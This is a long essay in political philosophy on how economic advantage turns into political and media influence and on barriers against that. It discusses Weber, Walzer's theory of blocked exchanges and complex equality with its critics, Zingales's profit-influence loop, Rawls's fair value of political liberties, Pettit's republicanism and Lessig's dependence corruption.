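# Keeping concentrated economic advantage from becoming political and media influence

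## What it means for wealth to turn into influence

A rich person or company can turn wealth into influence by paying for election advertisements, hiring people to lobby ministers, buying a newspaper, or endowing an institute whose experts journalists quote. Political philosophers, political scientists and lawyers have long studied how economic advantage becomes political and media influence, and most democracies have laws against parts of this. Hardly anyone disputes the ban on buying votes, but people constantly argue over caps on campaign spending, restrictions on lobbying and limits on how many newspapers or television stations one owner may hold. All these laws try to limit the influence wealth can bring, without redistributing the wealth itself.

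### Power, influence, conversion, barrier

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that one party to a social relationship will get their way even when others resist, "regardless of the basis on which this probability rests". Because power in this sense is a probability, a person can have it without using it. It can come from money, office, charm, weapons or specialised knowledge, as long as these make the person likely to prevail.

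Weber thought the concept of power was too broad for precise sociology, since almost any quality might, in some situation, let a person impose their will. He therefore defined a narrower concept, *Herrschaft* or command, as the probability that a given group of people will obey an order. Economic strength usually falls outside it. Even if a big bank can force other banks into a cartel, Weber would not say it has authority over them unless its managers can give them orders, expect obedience whatever the orders contain, and supervise the result. Otherwise the bank has influence, which Weber groups with that of an attractive person or a skilled debater. He adds that influence turns into authority gradually, with many steps between owing money and debt slavery.

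Influence is the ability to change what others decide without any right to command them. A minister can command her civil servants, but a donor, a columnist or a large employer can only influence her. They may do so so effectively that outsiders find it hard to tell their influence from command.

Conversion means using an advantage in one area of life to gain an advantage in another, as when a fortune made in shipping gives its owner a say over transport policy. A barrier is a rule or institution meant to stop or weaken a conversion without removing the original advantage. A cap on campaign donations is a barrier because the donor keeps the money, while a steep tax on large fortunes is not, because it reduces the fortune itself. Much of this vocabulary draws on the work of the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who calls a good "dominant" when having it lets people command many other goods,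 and calls a forbidden trade such as vote-buying a "blocked exchange".

### Bribery, persuasion and merely being rich

The crudest way to turn wealth into influence is bribery, in which someone pays an official for a particular decision. Most wealth that becomes influence does so without such a bargain. *Money Is the Gatekeeper of Politics*, an essay in La Vie des idées, reports that politicians do not commonly change their votes for money, and that donors more likely give to politicians who champion their economic interests. Such donations corrupt nobody, but they give politicians who share the donors' views more money to win elections with. Research of this kind may miss some bribes, because secret bargains leave few records. But if the pattern is roughly right, a law against bribery does not prevent most of the ways wealth becomes influence.

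Ordinary persuasion is harder to distinguish from influence that comes from wealth. A rich woman who wins readers over with a letter to her local paper owes her influence to her argument. If she pays to put the same letter on every billboard in the region, she owes part of her influence to her wealth. A rough test is to imagine the money gone and ask how much of the influence would remain. The test is hard to apply where the money had its effect long ago, for example through an expensive education or a famous surname. People who accept the test can still disagree about what it shows. Defenders of unlimited campaign spending see the billboards as persuasion that reaches more people, while critics see them as bought influence.

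A person can be rich without turning wealth into influence. A collector who spends a fortune on paintings and never contacts an official has an economic advantage but has converted none of it. However, Weber defines power as the probability that someone can get their way despite resistance, so the collector may have power without trying to use it. If the town council already avoids decisions that might annoy him, he has power over it even if he has never noticed.

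### Four ways money acts on politics

In *Money in Politics* (2012), the philosopher Thomas Christiano distinguishes four ways spending can influence a political system and matches each to an aspect of the democratic process.

Money for votes influences law and policy, mainly through the votes of lawmakers. For example, a property developer contributes to a councillor's re-election, and the councillor votes to let the developer build on a field outside town.

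Money acts as a gatekeeper when it affects who can run for office and what people discuss. A nurse who would make a good mayor may never run because she finds no backers to pay for leaflets, posters and staff, so voters never hear of her. The price of bus tickets can likewise stay out of a campaign if no candidate who cares about it can afford to run. La Vie des idées treats this gatekeeping as the main harm that money does, because a government chosen only from candidates with donors' backing responds less to what voters want.

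Money also shapes opinion. A soft-drinks company that faces a sugar tax pays for television advertisements and sends legislators studies that predict job losses. Some voters and legislators then sincerely come to oppose the tax. Christiano includes legislators' opinions as well as the public's, so much of what lobbyists do falls under this mechanism and involves no exchange of money for a vote.

The last mechanism is money as independent political power, which works through social and economic constraints on whether a policy can succeed. For example, a town council might drop a stricter rule on smoke because the owner of a factory that employs a third of the town could move production elsewhere. The owner influences the decision without paying anyone, and perhaps without saying anything.

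Christiano discusses corruption, inefficiency, distortion of public deliberation and political inequality as moral problems that arise from these mechanisms. Corruption describes the case of the developer and the councillor well, but it fits the factory case badly because everyone there may have behaved honestly. A complaint about the factory has to rest on something else, most plausibly the unequal weight of the owner's wishes. Christiano also discusses the conflict between political equality and free expression. That conflict is sharpest where money shapes opinion, because limiting spending there also limits speech.

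### Purchase and dependence

The developer and the soft-drinks company gain influence by buying something, whereas the factory owner influences the council without buying anything, because the town needs the factory. These two kinds of influence call for different barriers. A purchase has a payer, a payee, a sum and a date, so a law can forbid it, cap it or require the parties to disclose it. When influence comes from dependence, officials take an actor's interests into account because they expect to suffer if it withdraws its investment or services, and a register of lobbyists would have nothing to record. Political scientists call this second kind of influence structural power.

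People disagree about whether dependence wrongs anyone. In *The Uneasy Relationship Between Democracy and Capital* (2010), Christiano asks whether people can breach the norms of democratic decision-making simply by exercising their private property rights. He argues that, so far as they can, a commitment to democracy implies that private firms must cooperate with an elected government in pursuing its aims. An owner might answer that property includes the right to close a plant, and that nobody owes a town continued investment. The owner's reasons seem to matter a great deal. Leaving because a rule has made production unprofitable looks like an ordinary business decision, whereas threatening to leave to defeat the rule looks more like a veto that voters never granted. The council may be unable to tell the two apart.

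Actors can also create dependence on purpose. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration in the AI supply chain, recounts the economist Albert Hirschman's 1945 argument that a large country can steer trade toward smaller partners and then exploit their reliance on it. The steering may cost money, but the influence that follows requires no further payment, so a purchase and the dependence it creates can be two stages of one strategy. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Imogen Stead and Hobbs start from Weber's definition of power and describe a possible modern version, in which whoever controls AI infrastructure that governments and industries cannot do without uses that control to dictate terms and resist regulation. They present this as a scenario to guard against and do not claim that it has fully happened.

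Officials' dependence on owners of capital should not be exaggerated, because the threat of retaliation has often failed to stop redistribution. If owners could veto whatever they disliked, one would expect them to have responded to growing redistribution by refusing to invest, moving their money abroad or backing coups. Torben Iversen raises this puzzle in *Capitalism and Democracy* (2006) and observes that the welfare state has not collapsed and that globalisation has not pushed every country toward laissez-faire. Withdrawing capital may be costly, or owners may benefit from some of what the welfare state provides.

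### Why conversion is possible but not automatic

The sociologist Michael Mann gives a more general reason to expect such uneven results in *The Sources of Social Power*. He argues that societies form around four sources of power, which have "a relative degree of autonomy from each other". Ideological power, classically held by churches, rests on the human need for meaning, shared norms and ritual. Economic power comes from organising how people extract, make, distribute and consume goods. Military power is organised physical violence, and political power belongs to the state, which regulates a territory.

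One kind of power can turn into another because the four networks overlap and depend on one another. G. William Domhoff, in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, an exposition of Mann's theory, compares power to energy, which takes different forms, none of them basic. Economic power can become political power, and religious power can generate military power. In his European example, the wealthy gained a place in politics because rulers needed their money and loyalty. As medieval merchants traded over longer distances, they needed protection from bandits and petty rulers, so they lent states the money to raise larger armies. Between 1302 and 1315, disciplined infantry defeated mounted nobles in a series of battles, and the nobles also began to look to the state for standing armies to protect their lands. Rulers could not afford large armies without the loyalty of lords and merchants.

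A society can hold a great deal of wealth without letting the wealthy rule. In Domhoff's account of China, farming surpluses and trade helped to sustain the state but stayed under its control, and merchants never had a long period of independence like the one that weak states allowed in medieval Europe. This is a quick sketch of a very long history, and specialists would want to qualify it.

Modern science has enormously increased what people can do together, but Mann finds that scientists have very little power over others because they put their knowledge at the service of those who hold economic, political or military power. Even the invention of nuclear power did not put physicists in charge. An immense advantage can therefore bring its holders little influence if they lack an organisation through which to press their will, or do not try to.

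Mann and Domhoff disagree about how much of this variety survives in modern capitalism. Domhoff holds that the economic network predominates in the United States and produces class domination. Mann insists that no single source can determine the overall structure of a society, and he leaves the question of whether one is ultimately primary until the end of his fourth volume. For the design of barriers, this disagreement is about degree. Rules can make it harder for money to pass into politics if institutions determine how easily it does so, but the rules will tend to be weak if the economic network already dominates the state that writes them.

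### The loop

Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, turned that last worry into an argument about large companies. Luigi Zingales, an economist, starts from their size. Some have annual revenues higher than those of many national governments, and among the largest in 2015 he found publicity departments far bigger than the head office of a US presidential campaign, legal teams that outnumbered the Justice Department's, and enough money to capture a majority of elected representatives through donations, lobbying and even bribes. (Capture is the situation in which a public body serves the interests it is supposed to regulate.)

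The mechanism he identified is a loop in which a company uses the profits from its market power to gain political influence, then uses that influence to protect its market power. For example, a company that runs the only ferry service to an island can charge high fares because passengers have no alternative. The profits give it the means to act politically, and the threat of losing them to a rival gives it the motive. It donates to campaigns and hires lobbyists, and the regional assembly adopts a licensing rule that only established operators can meet. The rule keeps the rival out, fares stay high, and the company spends part of the proceeds defending the rule at the next election.

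Zingales's comparisons of size show what the largest firms could afford, not that any firm has bought a legislature. Companies with opposed interests also often spend against each other, which can slow or break the loop. Still, his argument implies that a weak barrier can get weaker, because those who gain influence can use it to gain more and to undermine the barrier. Akimitsu discusses Zingales alongside the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, whose 2008 model shows how elites can respond to a change in formal institutions by investing in informal power that reduces its effect. A reform that closes one route to influence may raise the return on the others.

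A society that wants both large private fortunes and equal citizens therefore has to rely on the barriers between wealth and influence holding under pressure from the people they constrain. That may be feasible for money, which somebody has to spend, usually through an account, before it affects politics. It may be much less feasible for an advantage that others depend on every day, such as the only port in a region or, more recently, the chips and data centres on which AI systems run. Can rules stop an advantage from turning into influence while the advantage itself remains, and does the answer depend on the kind of advantage?

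## Walzer's case for keeping money in its own sphere

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Michael Walzer argued that a society can live with large differences of wealth so long as money buys only what ought to be for sale. Walzer was a democratic socialist who edited the left-wing magazine *Dissent* for almost forty years, and he wanted a kind of equality that did not require everyone to have the same amount of anything. He based his argument on a claim about what goods mean, and critics have attacked every step of it.

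### From what a good means to who should have it

Walzer's "goods" include commodities, medical care, education, public office, honour, love, membership of a community and political power. People create these goods together, and in doing so they give each one a social meaning, a common understanding of what it is and what it is for. Reiner (2025), in *Walzer and Justice*, repeats Walzer's example of bread, which can be nourishment, a religious symbol or a gesture of hospitality. If a society's gods demanded that people burn their bread, no outsider could insist that bread was really for eating.

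Walzer then claims that the meaning of a good determines how people should distribute it. Anyone who understands what medicine is for will see that it should go to the sick. Public honour should go to those who deserve it, and offices to those with the right qualifications. Each good, or family of related goods, forms a "sphere" with its own criterion for distribution. The market is also a sphere, and Walzer accepts that people may grow rich within it through skill and luck.

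From this he draws a general rule that having money, an office or an admired family name is by itself no reason to receive some other good whose meaning has nothing to do with it. A hospital breaks the rule if it moves a banker up the queue for surgery because he is rich, but not if it does so because he is the sickest patient.

Walzer calls it tyranny to break the rule. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *spheres of justice 3* (2019), he describes converting one good into an unrelated one as invading a sphere where other people properly rule. Persuasive politicians may hold political power, since persuasion is how people are supposed to win it in a democracy. But a minister acts tyrannically if she uses her office to get her children into a better school, and so does a donor who uses his fortune to get a decision from her.

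Walzer distinguishes the dominance of a good from the monopoly of it, which people often confuse. A group monopolises a good when it holds it against all rivals, whether or not the good brings the group anything else. A handful of grandmasters may monopolise chess titles and get little else from them. A good is dominant when people who have it can use it to get other goods. Money would be dominant in a country that spread it fairly widely but let it buy judges, university places and seats in parliament, even though nobody monopolised it. Egalitarians have mostly attacked the monopoly of money by trying to share it out. Walzer would attack dominance first, and he calls the result complex equality. Under it, one citizen may earn ten times as much as her neighbour, or beat him in an election, but neither success helps her in any other part of life.

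### Why not equalise the money?

Walzer calls the rival ideal simple equality, a condition in which everyone has the same amount of money and everything is for sale. He argues that it would not last, because people would trade, save and spend, and some would soon have more than others. The state would have to intervene repeatedly to restore the balance. Meanwhile people would compete by other means, above all education, and the well-educated would take the place of the rich. A state strong enough to restrain all these groups would become the most valuable prize in the society, and ambitious people would seek office instead of wealth. If the citizens weakened the state to prevent this, it could no longer restrain the new monopolies.

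The first half of this argument resembles one by the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, who also held that free exchange upsets any fixed pattern of holdings. Arneson (1990), in *Against "Complex Equality"*, replied that the argument proves much less than Walzer needs. An egalitarian need not put everything up for sale, and a society could equalise incomes while still forbidding trade in votes and jury verdicts. Arneson also restates the ideal as equal purchasing power over a lifetime, which ordinary shopping does not upset. Someone who spends all her money on cotton candy has had her share, and the state owes her nothing more. He adds that a moderate egalitarian can ignore small gaps, try to narrow large ones, and give way when equality conflicts with something more important.

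Arneson's reply seems right, though limited. Walzer gives good reasons to think that equal money would not be enough and that enforcing strict equality would have serious drawbacks, but he does not show that a society should leave very large fortunes alone. Anyone who proposes to rely on barriers instead of redistribution still needs a reason to think those fortunes are harmless once the barriers are up.

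### The things money may not buy

Walzer's main tool against the dominance of money is the blocked exchange. He lists fourteen that he thinks already exist in the United States. Nobody may buy or sell human beings, political power and influence, criminal justice, or the basic freedoms of speech, press, religion and assembly. The state may not sell the right to marry and have children, the right to leave the country, or exemption from military service and jury duty. Political offices may not be bought or sold, and people may buy basic services such as police protection and schooling only at the margins. The law bars desperate bargains, such as a contract to work for less than the minimum wage. The list also includes prizes and honours, divine grace, love and friendship, and sales that the criminal law prohibits, such as contract killing.

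Walzer says that political power and influence may not be bought or sold, so citizens may not sell their votes and officials may not sell their decisions. He notes that some societies have treated gifts as a normal part of officials' pay. He thinks this makes sense only where people do not yet clearly distinguish an office from the person who holds it. Republics do make that distinction, and the Athenians wrote increasingly elaborate rules against bribery as more citizens shared in office.

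His explanation is narrower than its title, since it does not cover a company that advertises against a tax but buys neither votes nor decisions. Walzer touches on this case in his entry on the basic freedoms, where he says that talking, worshipping and meeting cost little. Reaching a large audience quickly is expensive, he adds, but that is a matter of influence and power, not of freedom. By his own classification, then, a person who buys a mass audience is buying influence, which Walzer has just said nobody may buy. His list includes no rule for such purchases.

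The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised this weakness in his 1983 review of the book for The New York Review of Books. Wealth influences politics mainly by buying television time, he wrote, and Americans disagree about which sphere television time belongs to. Supporters of campaign spending limits say that money should not buy office, while opponents say that the limits violate property rights and free speech. Both sides can appeal to beliefs that Americans actually hold.

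The philosopher Judith Andre found a different problem with the list in her article "Blocked Exchanges: A Taxonomy". Walzer groups together things that money cannot buy for quite different reasons. Some, such as divine grace, cannot be owned in the relevant way, and others, such as friendship, cannot be transferred. Still others could easily be sold if a law or a strong custom did not prevent it. Votes are in this last group, so a ban is needed, and a secret ballot helps because the buyer cannot check how the seller voted. Influence over public opinion is harder to classify because nobody sells it directly. It builds up through lawful spending on paper, airtime and salaries. A legislator who wants to stop money from becoming influence therefore has to restrict some of that spending and defend each restriction separately.

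Thirteen years before Walzer, the economist James Tobin defended a shorter list of limits without any theory of social meanings. In "On Limiting the Domain of Inequality" (1970), he argued that a society should share out certain scarce goods more equally than it shares income, a view he called specific egalitarianism. Economists tend to resist this and advise giving cash to people who are too poor to buy what they need, so that they can choose for themselves. Tobin took that advice seriously but made exceptions for some goods, among them votes, military service and food in wartime. He remarked that any good economics student could prove that a trade in votes would benefit both the buyer and the seller, but he supported the ban because such a trade would concentrate political power among the rich, especially those who owed their riches to government privilege. His reason depends on who would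 end up in control, not on what Americans think a vote means. It also depends on the fact that a country cannot create more voting power by printing more ballots, so whatever one person gains, others lose.

### The town that George Pullman owned

In 1880 George Pullman, who had made his fortune from railway sleeping cars, began to build a town for his workers on land south of Chicago. Pullman, Illinois, had brick houses, parks, a library and a theatre, and visitors admired it. The company owned all of it. Residents could rent but not buy, the company decided what they could do on its property, and it could evict them at short notice. Some observers at the time thought the town well run but somewhat feudal. When business collapsed in 1893, the company cut wages but not rents, and the strike that followed in 1894 grew into a national railway boycott. In 1898 the Supreme Court of Illinois ordered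 the company to sell the property it did not need for manufacturing.

Walzer uses the Pullman case to show how a rich man can govern others without buying votes. Pullman paid for the land and buildings honestly and did nothing wrong within the market. But the residents of a town live under common rules, and in a democracy they should have a say in making them. Pullman made the rules because he owned the town, and Walzer objects to this regardless of how well Pullman governed. Dworkin, who rejects most of Walzer's theory, summarises the example as a man who tried to own his employees' lives as he owned their machines.

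Nobody had to live in Pullman's town, but people can also leave a badly governed city or country, and few would say that this makes up for having no vote in it. Walzer then extends the argument to the factory. If owning the houses did not entitle Pullman to govern the tenants, it is hard to see why owning the machines entitled him to govern the workers, who spent most of their waking hours under his managers' orders. Walzer concludes that once a firm grows past a modest size, the people who work in it should share in running it. Many readers accept the argument about the town but not the one about the factory. They can say that a firm has a limited purpose, and that workers can change employers more easily than families can change towns, though the difference is small in a town with one employer.

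The remedy in the Pullman case was also unusual, because the court made the company sell its streets and houses, which left the owners about as rich as before but took away their control over the residents. The court did not tax Pullman's fortune or regulate his dealings with politicians. A barrier can thus limit the kinds of things a rich person may own. This could be useful wherever influence comes from other people's dependence on an asset, and some critics of large technology firms compare the firms' digital services to company towns.

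Walzer's 1984 essay "Liberalism and the Art of Separation" placed the same idea in a longer history. Liberals, he wrote, won freedom by separating church from state, universities from political control, private life from public life, and the market from the government. Because they worried mostly about the power of rulers, they treated the market as a place of liberty and didn't notice the power that grew inside it. Great fortunes shape public policy, and large companies govern their employees. Walzer wanted liberals to finish what they had begun by separating politics and the workplace from wealth.

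The state is the obvious candidate to keep money in its own sphere, but Walzer knew that it was dangerous. He therefore matched the limits on money with a list of limits on political power, and treated violations of either as tyranny. Officials may not enslave people, control whom they marry, corrupt the courts, sell their own decisions, seize property arbitrarily, dictate religious practice, or censor political argument.

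*Michael Walzer's Republican Theory of Distributive Justice* (Knoll 2019) identifies a tension in Walzer's argument. Walzer objected to simple equality partly because it would need continual state intervention. He claimed that complex equality would not, because ordinary people would defend their own spheres: doctors would refuse to sell places in the queue, and teachers would refuse to sell grades. Yet elsewhere in the same book, Walzer writes that political power defends the boundaries of all the spheres. Arneson observes that spheres overlap, since health care is both a commodity and a need, and that only the state can settle the disputes that follow. Knoll adds that Walzer never explains what would stop officeholders from invading other spheres, and that he has a theory of democracy but no theory of government. If both critics are right, Walzer has lost his best reason for preferring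 barriers between spheres over redistribution, because both strategies need a strong state that somebody will want to capture.

### Whose meanings?

Dworkin's deepest objection is to the premise underlying the rest of Walzer's argument, that a society shares an understanding of what its goods mean. Walzer infers from Medicare and Medicaid, which pay for the medical care of the old and some of the poor, that Americans think medicine should be distributed according to need. But Americans also allow the middle classes to buy far better care than the poor receive, and Dworkin asks why that isn't evidence of medicine's "social meaning" too. People who argue about justice are usually arguing about which principle applies, and they would have little to argue over if they already shared an understanding. Mullenix (1984), in *The Limits of Complex Equality*, likewise complained that Walzer takes too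 little account of social diversity and offers no clear method for resolving conflicts.

Walzer had anticipated part of this. He wrote that when people disagree about the meaning of a good, a just society is faithful to the disagreement and provides institutions for expressing and settling it. Dworkin found this answer mysterious. A country has to decide whether to let political action committees (groups that raise and spend money on elections) finance its campaigns, and he could not see how it could decide and still be faithful to both sides.

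Walzer's theory also raises a worry about relativism. He accepted that a caste system could be just in a society whose members believed in it. By the same reasoning, a society that sincerely regarded public office as the natural reward of wealth would do nothing wrong in selling it. Dworkin objects that people in his own society have always treated justice as a standard for criticising their customs, so a theory that defers to custom also misdescribes those customs.

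In the most recent defence, Reiner reads Walzer as claiming that whatever understandings members of a society have grow out of a particular history, not that they agree about everything. On this reading, a critic does better to hold people to their own deeper commitments than to principles detached from any society. Walzer's argument about medicine, for example, starts from the value that modern people place on a long and healthy life, which hardly anyone disputes. He infers from this that care should go to the sick. A person who rejects that conclusion has to show either that people care less about long life than they seem to, or that selling medicine is compatible with caring about it.

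That helps Walzer more on medicine than on campaign spending. Most citizens of a democracy would probably agree that elections should let the people choose their government, and they could also agree that everyone should be free to argue for a candidate. These commitments conflict in the dispute over television time, and examining either one more deeply will not show which should give way.

Waldron (1995), in *Money and Complex Equality*, objects to how Walzer treats money. Walzer sorts goods largely by whether people may exchange them for money, and Waldron thinks this misunderstands what money does. A public hospital that treats patients strictly according to need still pays its nurses, buys its bandages, and has to decide whether a new scanner is worth its price. Money is used throughout medicine without corrupting it. If so, the presence of money cannot mark the boundary of a sphere,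 and something else must make a wrongful purchase wrong. Waldron proposes a different explanation of why some monetary transactions are wrong, and he wants people to question the meanings of goods, not just consult them. In politics, parties have to pay for halls, leaflets and staff, so banning money from elections would make them impossible to hold. The argument should instead be for some limit on whose money counts and how much of it.

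### How much inequality complex equality permits

Arneson points out that even if people agreed on what each good means, and nobody converted an advantage in one sphere into an advantage in another, the same few people could still come top in every sphere, each time for the right reasons and by enormous margins. A clever, healthy, charming woman might earn the highest income, win the best university place and then win the election. The definition of complex equality allows this, and Arneson concludes that complex equality is equality in name only.

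Walzer had replied in advance that such a society was unlikely, and that if it did come about, it would suggest that a society of equals was never a real possibility. Arneson thinks this reply shows that Walzer still relies on the ordinary idea of equality that complex equality was supposed to replace, since he must be using it when he calls the imagined society inegalitarian. Walzer later called his expectation a democratic wager. He thought that people's talents and the goods they want vary so much that it is worth betting against one group winning everything. Reiner, who sets out the wager, notes that Walzer also sees how class, ethnicity and race let advantages pass from one sphere into another in subtle and indirect ways.

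In a 1995 volume that Walzer edited with the political theorist David Miller, the political theorist Adam Swift wrote a chapter on the sociology of complex equality that examined whether advantages balance out in practice. Research on social class gives little support to the hope that they do. The children of well-paid parents tend to do better at school, people with more schooling tend to earn more, and people with higher incomes tend to be healthier and more active in politics. These links often arise without anyone buying something Walzer would forbid. Parents read to their children, move to a quieter street, or pass on the confidence to speak at a public meeting. A law against selling school places would not prevent any of this. Anyone who hopes that advantages will balance out therefore needs to reduce the inequalities themselves, or accept that barriers will stop the crudest ways of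 turning one advantage into another but allow many others.

Miller defends complex equality by reading Walzer as describing a society in which people's equal status outweighs their unequal standing in particular spheres. A rich man may be bad at football and a poor one may chair the parish council, and when they meet, neither is simply the other's superior. Much of this equal status comes from citizenship, which everyone holds in the same form. The picture is attractive, but it relies on success being dispersed across spheres, which Swift's evidence puts in doubt.

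Walzer replied to Arneson in the 1995 volume that complex equality is a version of equality, and that people living under it would be more equal than they are now by at least one measure, since far fewer of them would be in a position to dominate others. Knoll builds his interpretation on this reply. He takes the measure to be freedom in the republican sense, which means not living at the mercy of a more powerful person. On this reading, Walzer is a simple egalitarian after all, because he wants everyone to have this freedom equally.

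Knoll's interpretation fits the text well. Walzer writes in his preface that the aim of political egalitarianism is a society free from domination, with "no more bowing and scraping". But the interpretation does not fully answer Arneson's argument that separating the spheres does nothing to prevent domination within them. A boss whose authority stops at the factory gate can still bully the workers inside, and feudal lords dominated their serfs in ways that their society's idea of honour approved. Gregory, though sympathetic to Walzer's method, goes further in *The Moral Ontology of Walzerian Social Criticism*. He argues that anyone who takes the criteria of the separate spheres seriously will find a good deal of legitimate hierarchy in Western democracies, and that imposing an egalitarian pattern on them would be unjust. If Gregory is right, applying Walzer's theory faithfully could lead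 to conservative conclusions.

### What a defender has to keep

Much of this criticism does not undermine the case against buying political power. The philosopher Debra Satz shows why in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, a response to Michael Sandel, who holds that markets can corrupt the goods they trade. She argues that a good's meaning rarely settles whether people may sell it. Someone can regard food as a basic need and see nothing wrong with selling spaghetti, and a believer can buy a Bible without thinking that the price measures its worth. She suggests that people object to a market in kidneys because the rich would get them first. In support, she cites a chain of sixty people who bartered to arrange kidney transplants for their relatives. The chain drew no such objection, and nobody in it could use money to get an organ. Lobbyists who buy political influence raise the same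 concern about fairness, because what the wealthy few obtain affects everyone else.

Satz argues in *Noxious Markets* that a society has to block or regulate particular markets if people are to be equals as democratic citizens. A defender of barriers can adopt this claim without the theory of social meanings. Even where people disagree about what politics is for, political power is a special case, because a law that one man buys, unlike a yacht, binds neighbours who had no part in the purchase. As Walzer saw, political power also controls the other boundaries, so a person who can buy legislators can have them rewrite the rules about schools, courts and medicine. Keeping money out of politics therefore matters much more than keeping it out of many smaller areas of life.

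The philosopher Christopher Freiman opposes even this reduced position. In *Vote Markets*, he argues that citizens should be allowed to sell their votes because both parties would gain and people are already free to vote selfishly or carelessly. He adds that other legal practices closely resemble vote-selling, and that a market would let those who care most about an election express how much they care. He answers the objection that the rich would gain power by arguing that political inequality would be no greater than in democracies without vote markets. That may be too optimistic, since a new way to buy influence could add to the old ones instead of replacing them. But if he is right, the ban on vote-buying protects political equality much less than people assume, and defenders of equality have more reason to look for barriers against the older ways of buying influence.

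The defender therefore has to keep Walzer's claims that it is wrong for wealth to command political power and that rules can prevent this well enough to be worth having while the wealth stays in place. The first claim now needs a basis other than social meaning. Satz and Tobin base it on the equality of citizens, a principle that is easiest to apply where someone has bought something and harder to apply in a town like Pullman, where residents had no say even though no one had sold it.

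## Why unequal political influence is wrong

Two citizens can have one vote each while one of them has a hundred times the other's effect on what the government does. Most people think something is wrong with this if the difference comes from money, but they disagree about what it is. Four accounts explain the wrong without relying on Walzer's claims about what goods mean, and they support different barriers between wealth and political influence. John Rawls thought that the poorer citizen lacks a fair chance to influence politics. Philip Pettit's theory implies that she lives under the richer citizen's power. Lawrence Lessig objects that her representatives depend on someone other than her, and Tarunabh Khaitan objects that she may belong to a group with no prospect of power at all.

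### A fair chance, whatever one's class

The American philosopher John Rawls distinguished between having a liberty and being able to use it. A bus driver and a newspaper owner have the same freedom of speech, but the owner can do much more with hers. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls accepted most differences of this kind, provided that the economic inequalities behind them were just. He judged those inequalities by the difference principle, which allows one only if it makes the worst-off people better off than they would otherwise be. Critics pointed out that this could still permit large inequalities, and that the rich could use their wealth to get their way in politics.

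In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls gives special protection to the political liberties, such as voting and running for office. He argues that citizens with similar gifts and motivation should have roughly the same chance of influencing policy and winning office, whatever their class. He calls this the fair value of the political liberties. Because he makes it part of his first principle of justice, a government may not trade it for higher incomes. The guarantee does not require equal influence. A citizen who ignores politics can fairly have less influence than one who campaigns every weekend.

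Rawls guaranteed fair value for the political liberties alone, and Queralt and González-Ricoy give two reasons for doing so in *The Ballot and the Wallet*. First, political influence is competitive, so when poor citizens lose influence, everyone else's share of it grows. By contrast, a rich believer's pilgrimage becomes no more valuable to him when poor believers cannot afford one. Second, political liberties help decide what the state does. A state in which the rich travel more than the poor takes no side between them, but a state that gives the rich more say over its laws favours their view of what those laws should be.

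Queralt and González-Ricoy think that most of Rawls's arguments for the guarantee fail. He argued that people could not bear to live without equal basic liberties. Suffragettes did go to prison to get the vote, but a person who already has it might reasonably give up some influence for a better income. He also argued that politics develops a sense of justice, but raising a family or working with other people may do so too, and it does not follow that everyone's influence has to be equal. Finally, he thought that fair value was essential for just laws. However, equal citizens can pass unjust laws, and Rawls conceded that social scientists, not philosophers, would have to prove the connection.

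Another argument starts from self-respect, which Rawls considered the most important of the goods that a just society provides. A person has self-respect when she is securely convinced that her aims are worth pursuing and that she can pursue them. Friends and colleagues support this conviction, and so does the way strangers treat her in public life. Citizens owe it to one another to take each other's aims seriously and to give reasons for political demands that affect others. When wealth brings extra influence, the rich have less reason to do either. They need not persuade a poor neighbour if they can get a law that binds him anyway, since he cannot easily disobey it or leave the country. By allowing this, the state also signals that his views count for less. Citizens therefore cannot be fully secure in their self-respect without the fair value of political liberties.

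The claim concerns the reasons people have, not how they feel, so a cheerful poor man who never doubts his own worth does not refute it. A better objection, from the philosopher Christian Schemmel, is that people who lose out politically can sustain their self-respect by protesting together. Queralt and González-Ricoy reply that the rich could use their power against the protesters' associations, for instance by keeping them from joining a union. That reply depends on how much power the rich have. They cite Larry Bartels's estimate that US senators, in their votes, gave about 50 per cent more weight to the preferences of the richest third of voters than to those of the middle third, and no weight to those of the poorest third. Other political scientists dispute the size of such gaps. Even the richest third also need other people's votes to win an election, so they still have some reason to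 persuade them.

Rawls wanted to secure the fair value of political liberties with public money for parties and limits on private donations. He did not expect these barriers alone to be enough, so he also wanted limits on economic inequality that went beyond the difference principle. Freiman, in *Equal Political Liberties*, objects that limiting people's economic means of capturing political power also increases their motives to capture it.

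### Power that nobody uses

The Irish philosopher Pettit did much to revive the republican idea of freedom that Knoll finds in Walzer. In *Republicanism* (1997), he used the old example of a slave with a kindly master. The slave may always do as he pleases, but only because the master lets him, and he has to keep the master in a good mood. Pettit says the master dominates him, because the master can interfere whenever he likes and nothing holds him in check.

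Laws also interfere with people's lives, so a government can dominate its citizens. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit argued that it does not if citizens share equally in controlling it. He suggested that when a decision goes against someone, she should be able to regard it as tough luck rather than the work of a hostile will. She cannot do that if a few rich people can settle which laws pass. They can dominate others without being hostile or even taking an interest. The factory owner has never asked his town council for anything, but it avoids annoying him and so governs only with his permission.

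This makes republicans the natural critics of influence that comes from dependence, because they can object without proving a payment or a request. But the mere ability to interfere is very common. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that any sufficiently large group of citizens could gang up on a minority, and that no constitution could remove this ability. If ability is enough for domination, everybody is always dominated. Pettit's answer is that a crowd with no shared plan is not an agent and so dominates no one. This is reasonable, but it also implies that thousands of rich people who have never met and who want different things do not dominate anyone as a group. The republican complaint therefore fits a press baron, a dominant employer or a well-organised trade association much better than it fits "the rich".

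### Depending on the wrong people

US courts treat corruption narrowly, as bribery, and allow limits on donations to candidates to prevent corruption or its appearance. Some lawyers would abandon even this reason for limits, as *How to Win Elections and Influence Politicians* (Furst Johnson and Pardue, 2026) proposes. Lessig, a legal scholar at Harvard, thinks the courts' narrow definition misses most of what is wrong with American politics.

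In *Republic, Lost* (2011), Lawrence Lessig described "dependence corruption", in which an institution comes to depend on people other than those it is meant to depend on. The framers of the US Constitution meant the House of Representatives to depend on "the people alone", in the words of the *Federalist* essays. But candidates for Congress first have to raise large sums, mostly from a tiny share of the population, so they spend much of their time talking to donors and learn what donors like to hear. Lessig argues that Congress therefore depends on its funders as well as on the people, and that because the two groups differ, the institution is corrupt even if every member is honest. He illustrated this in a 2013 talk with an imaginary country called Lesterland, where candidates have to do well in an election open only to people named Lester before they can run in the general election.

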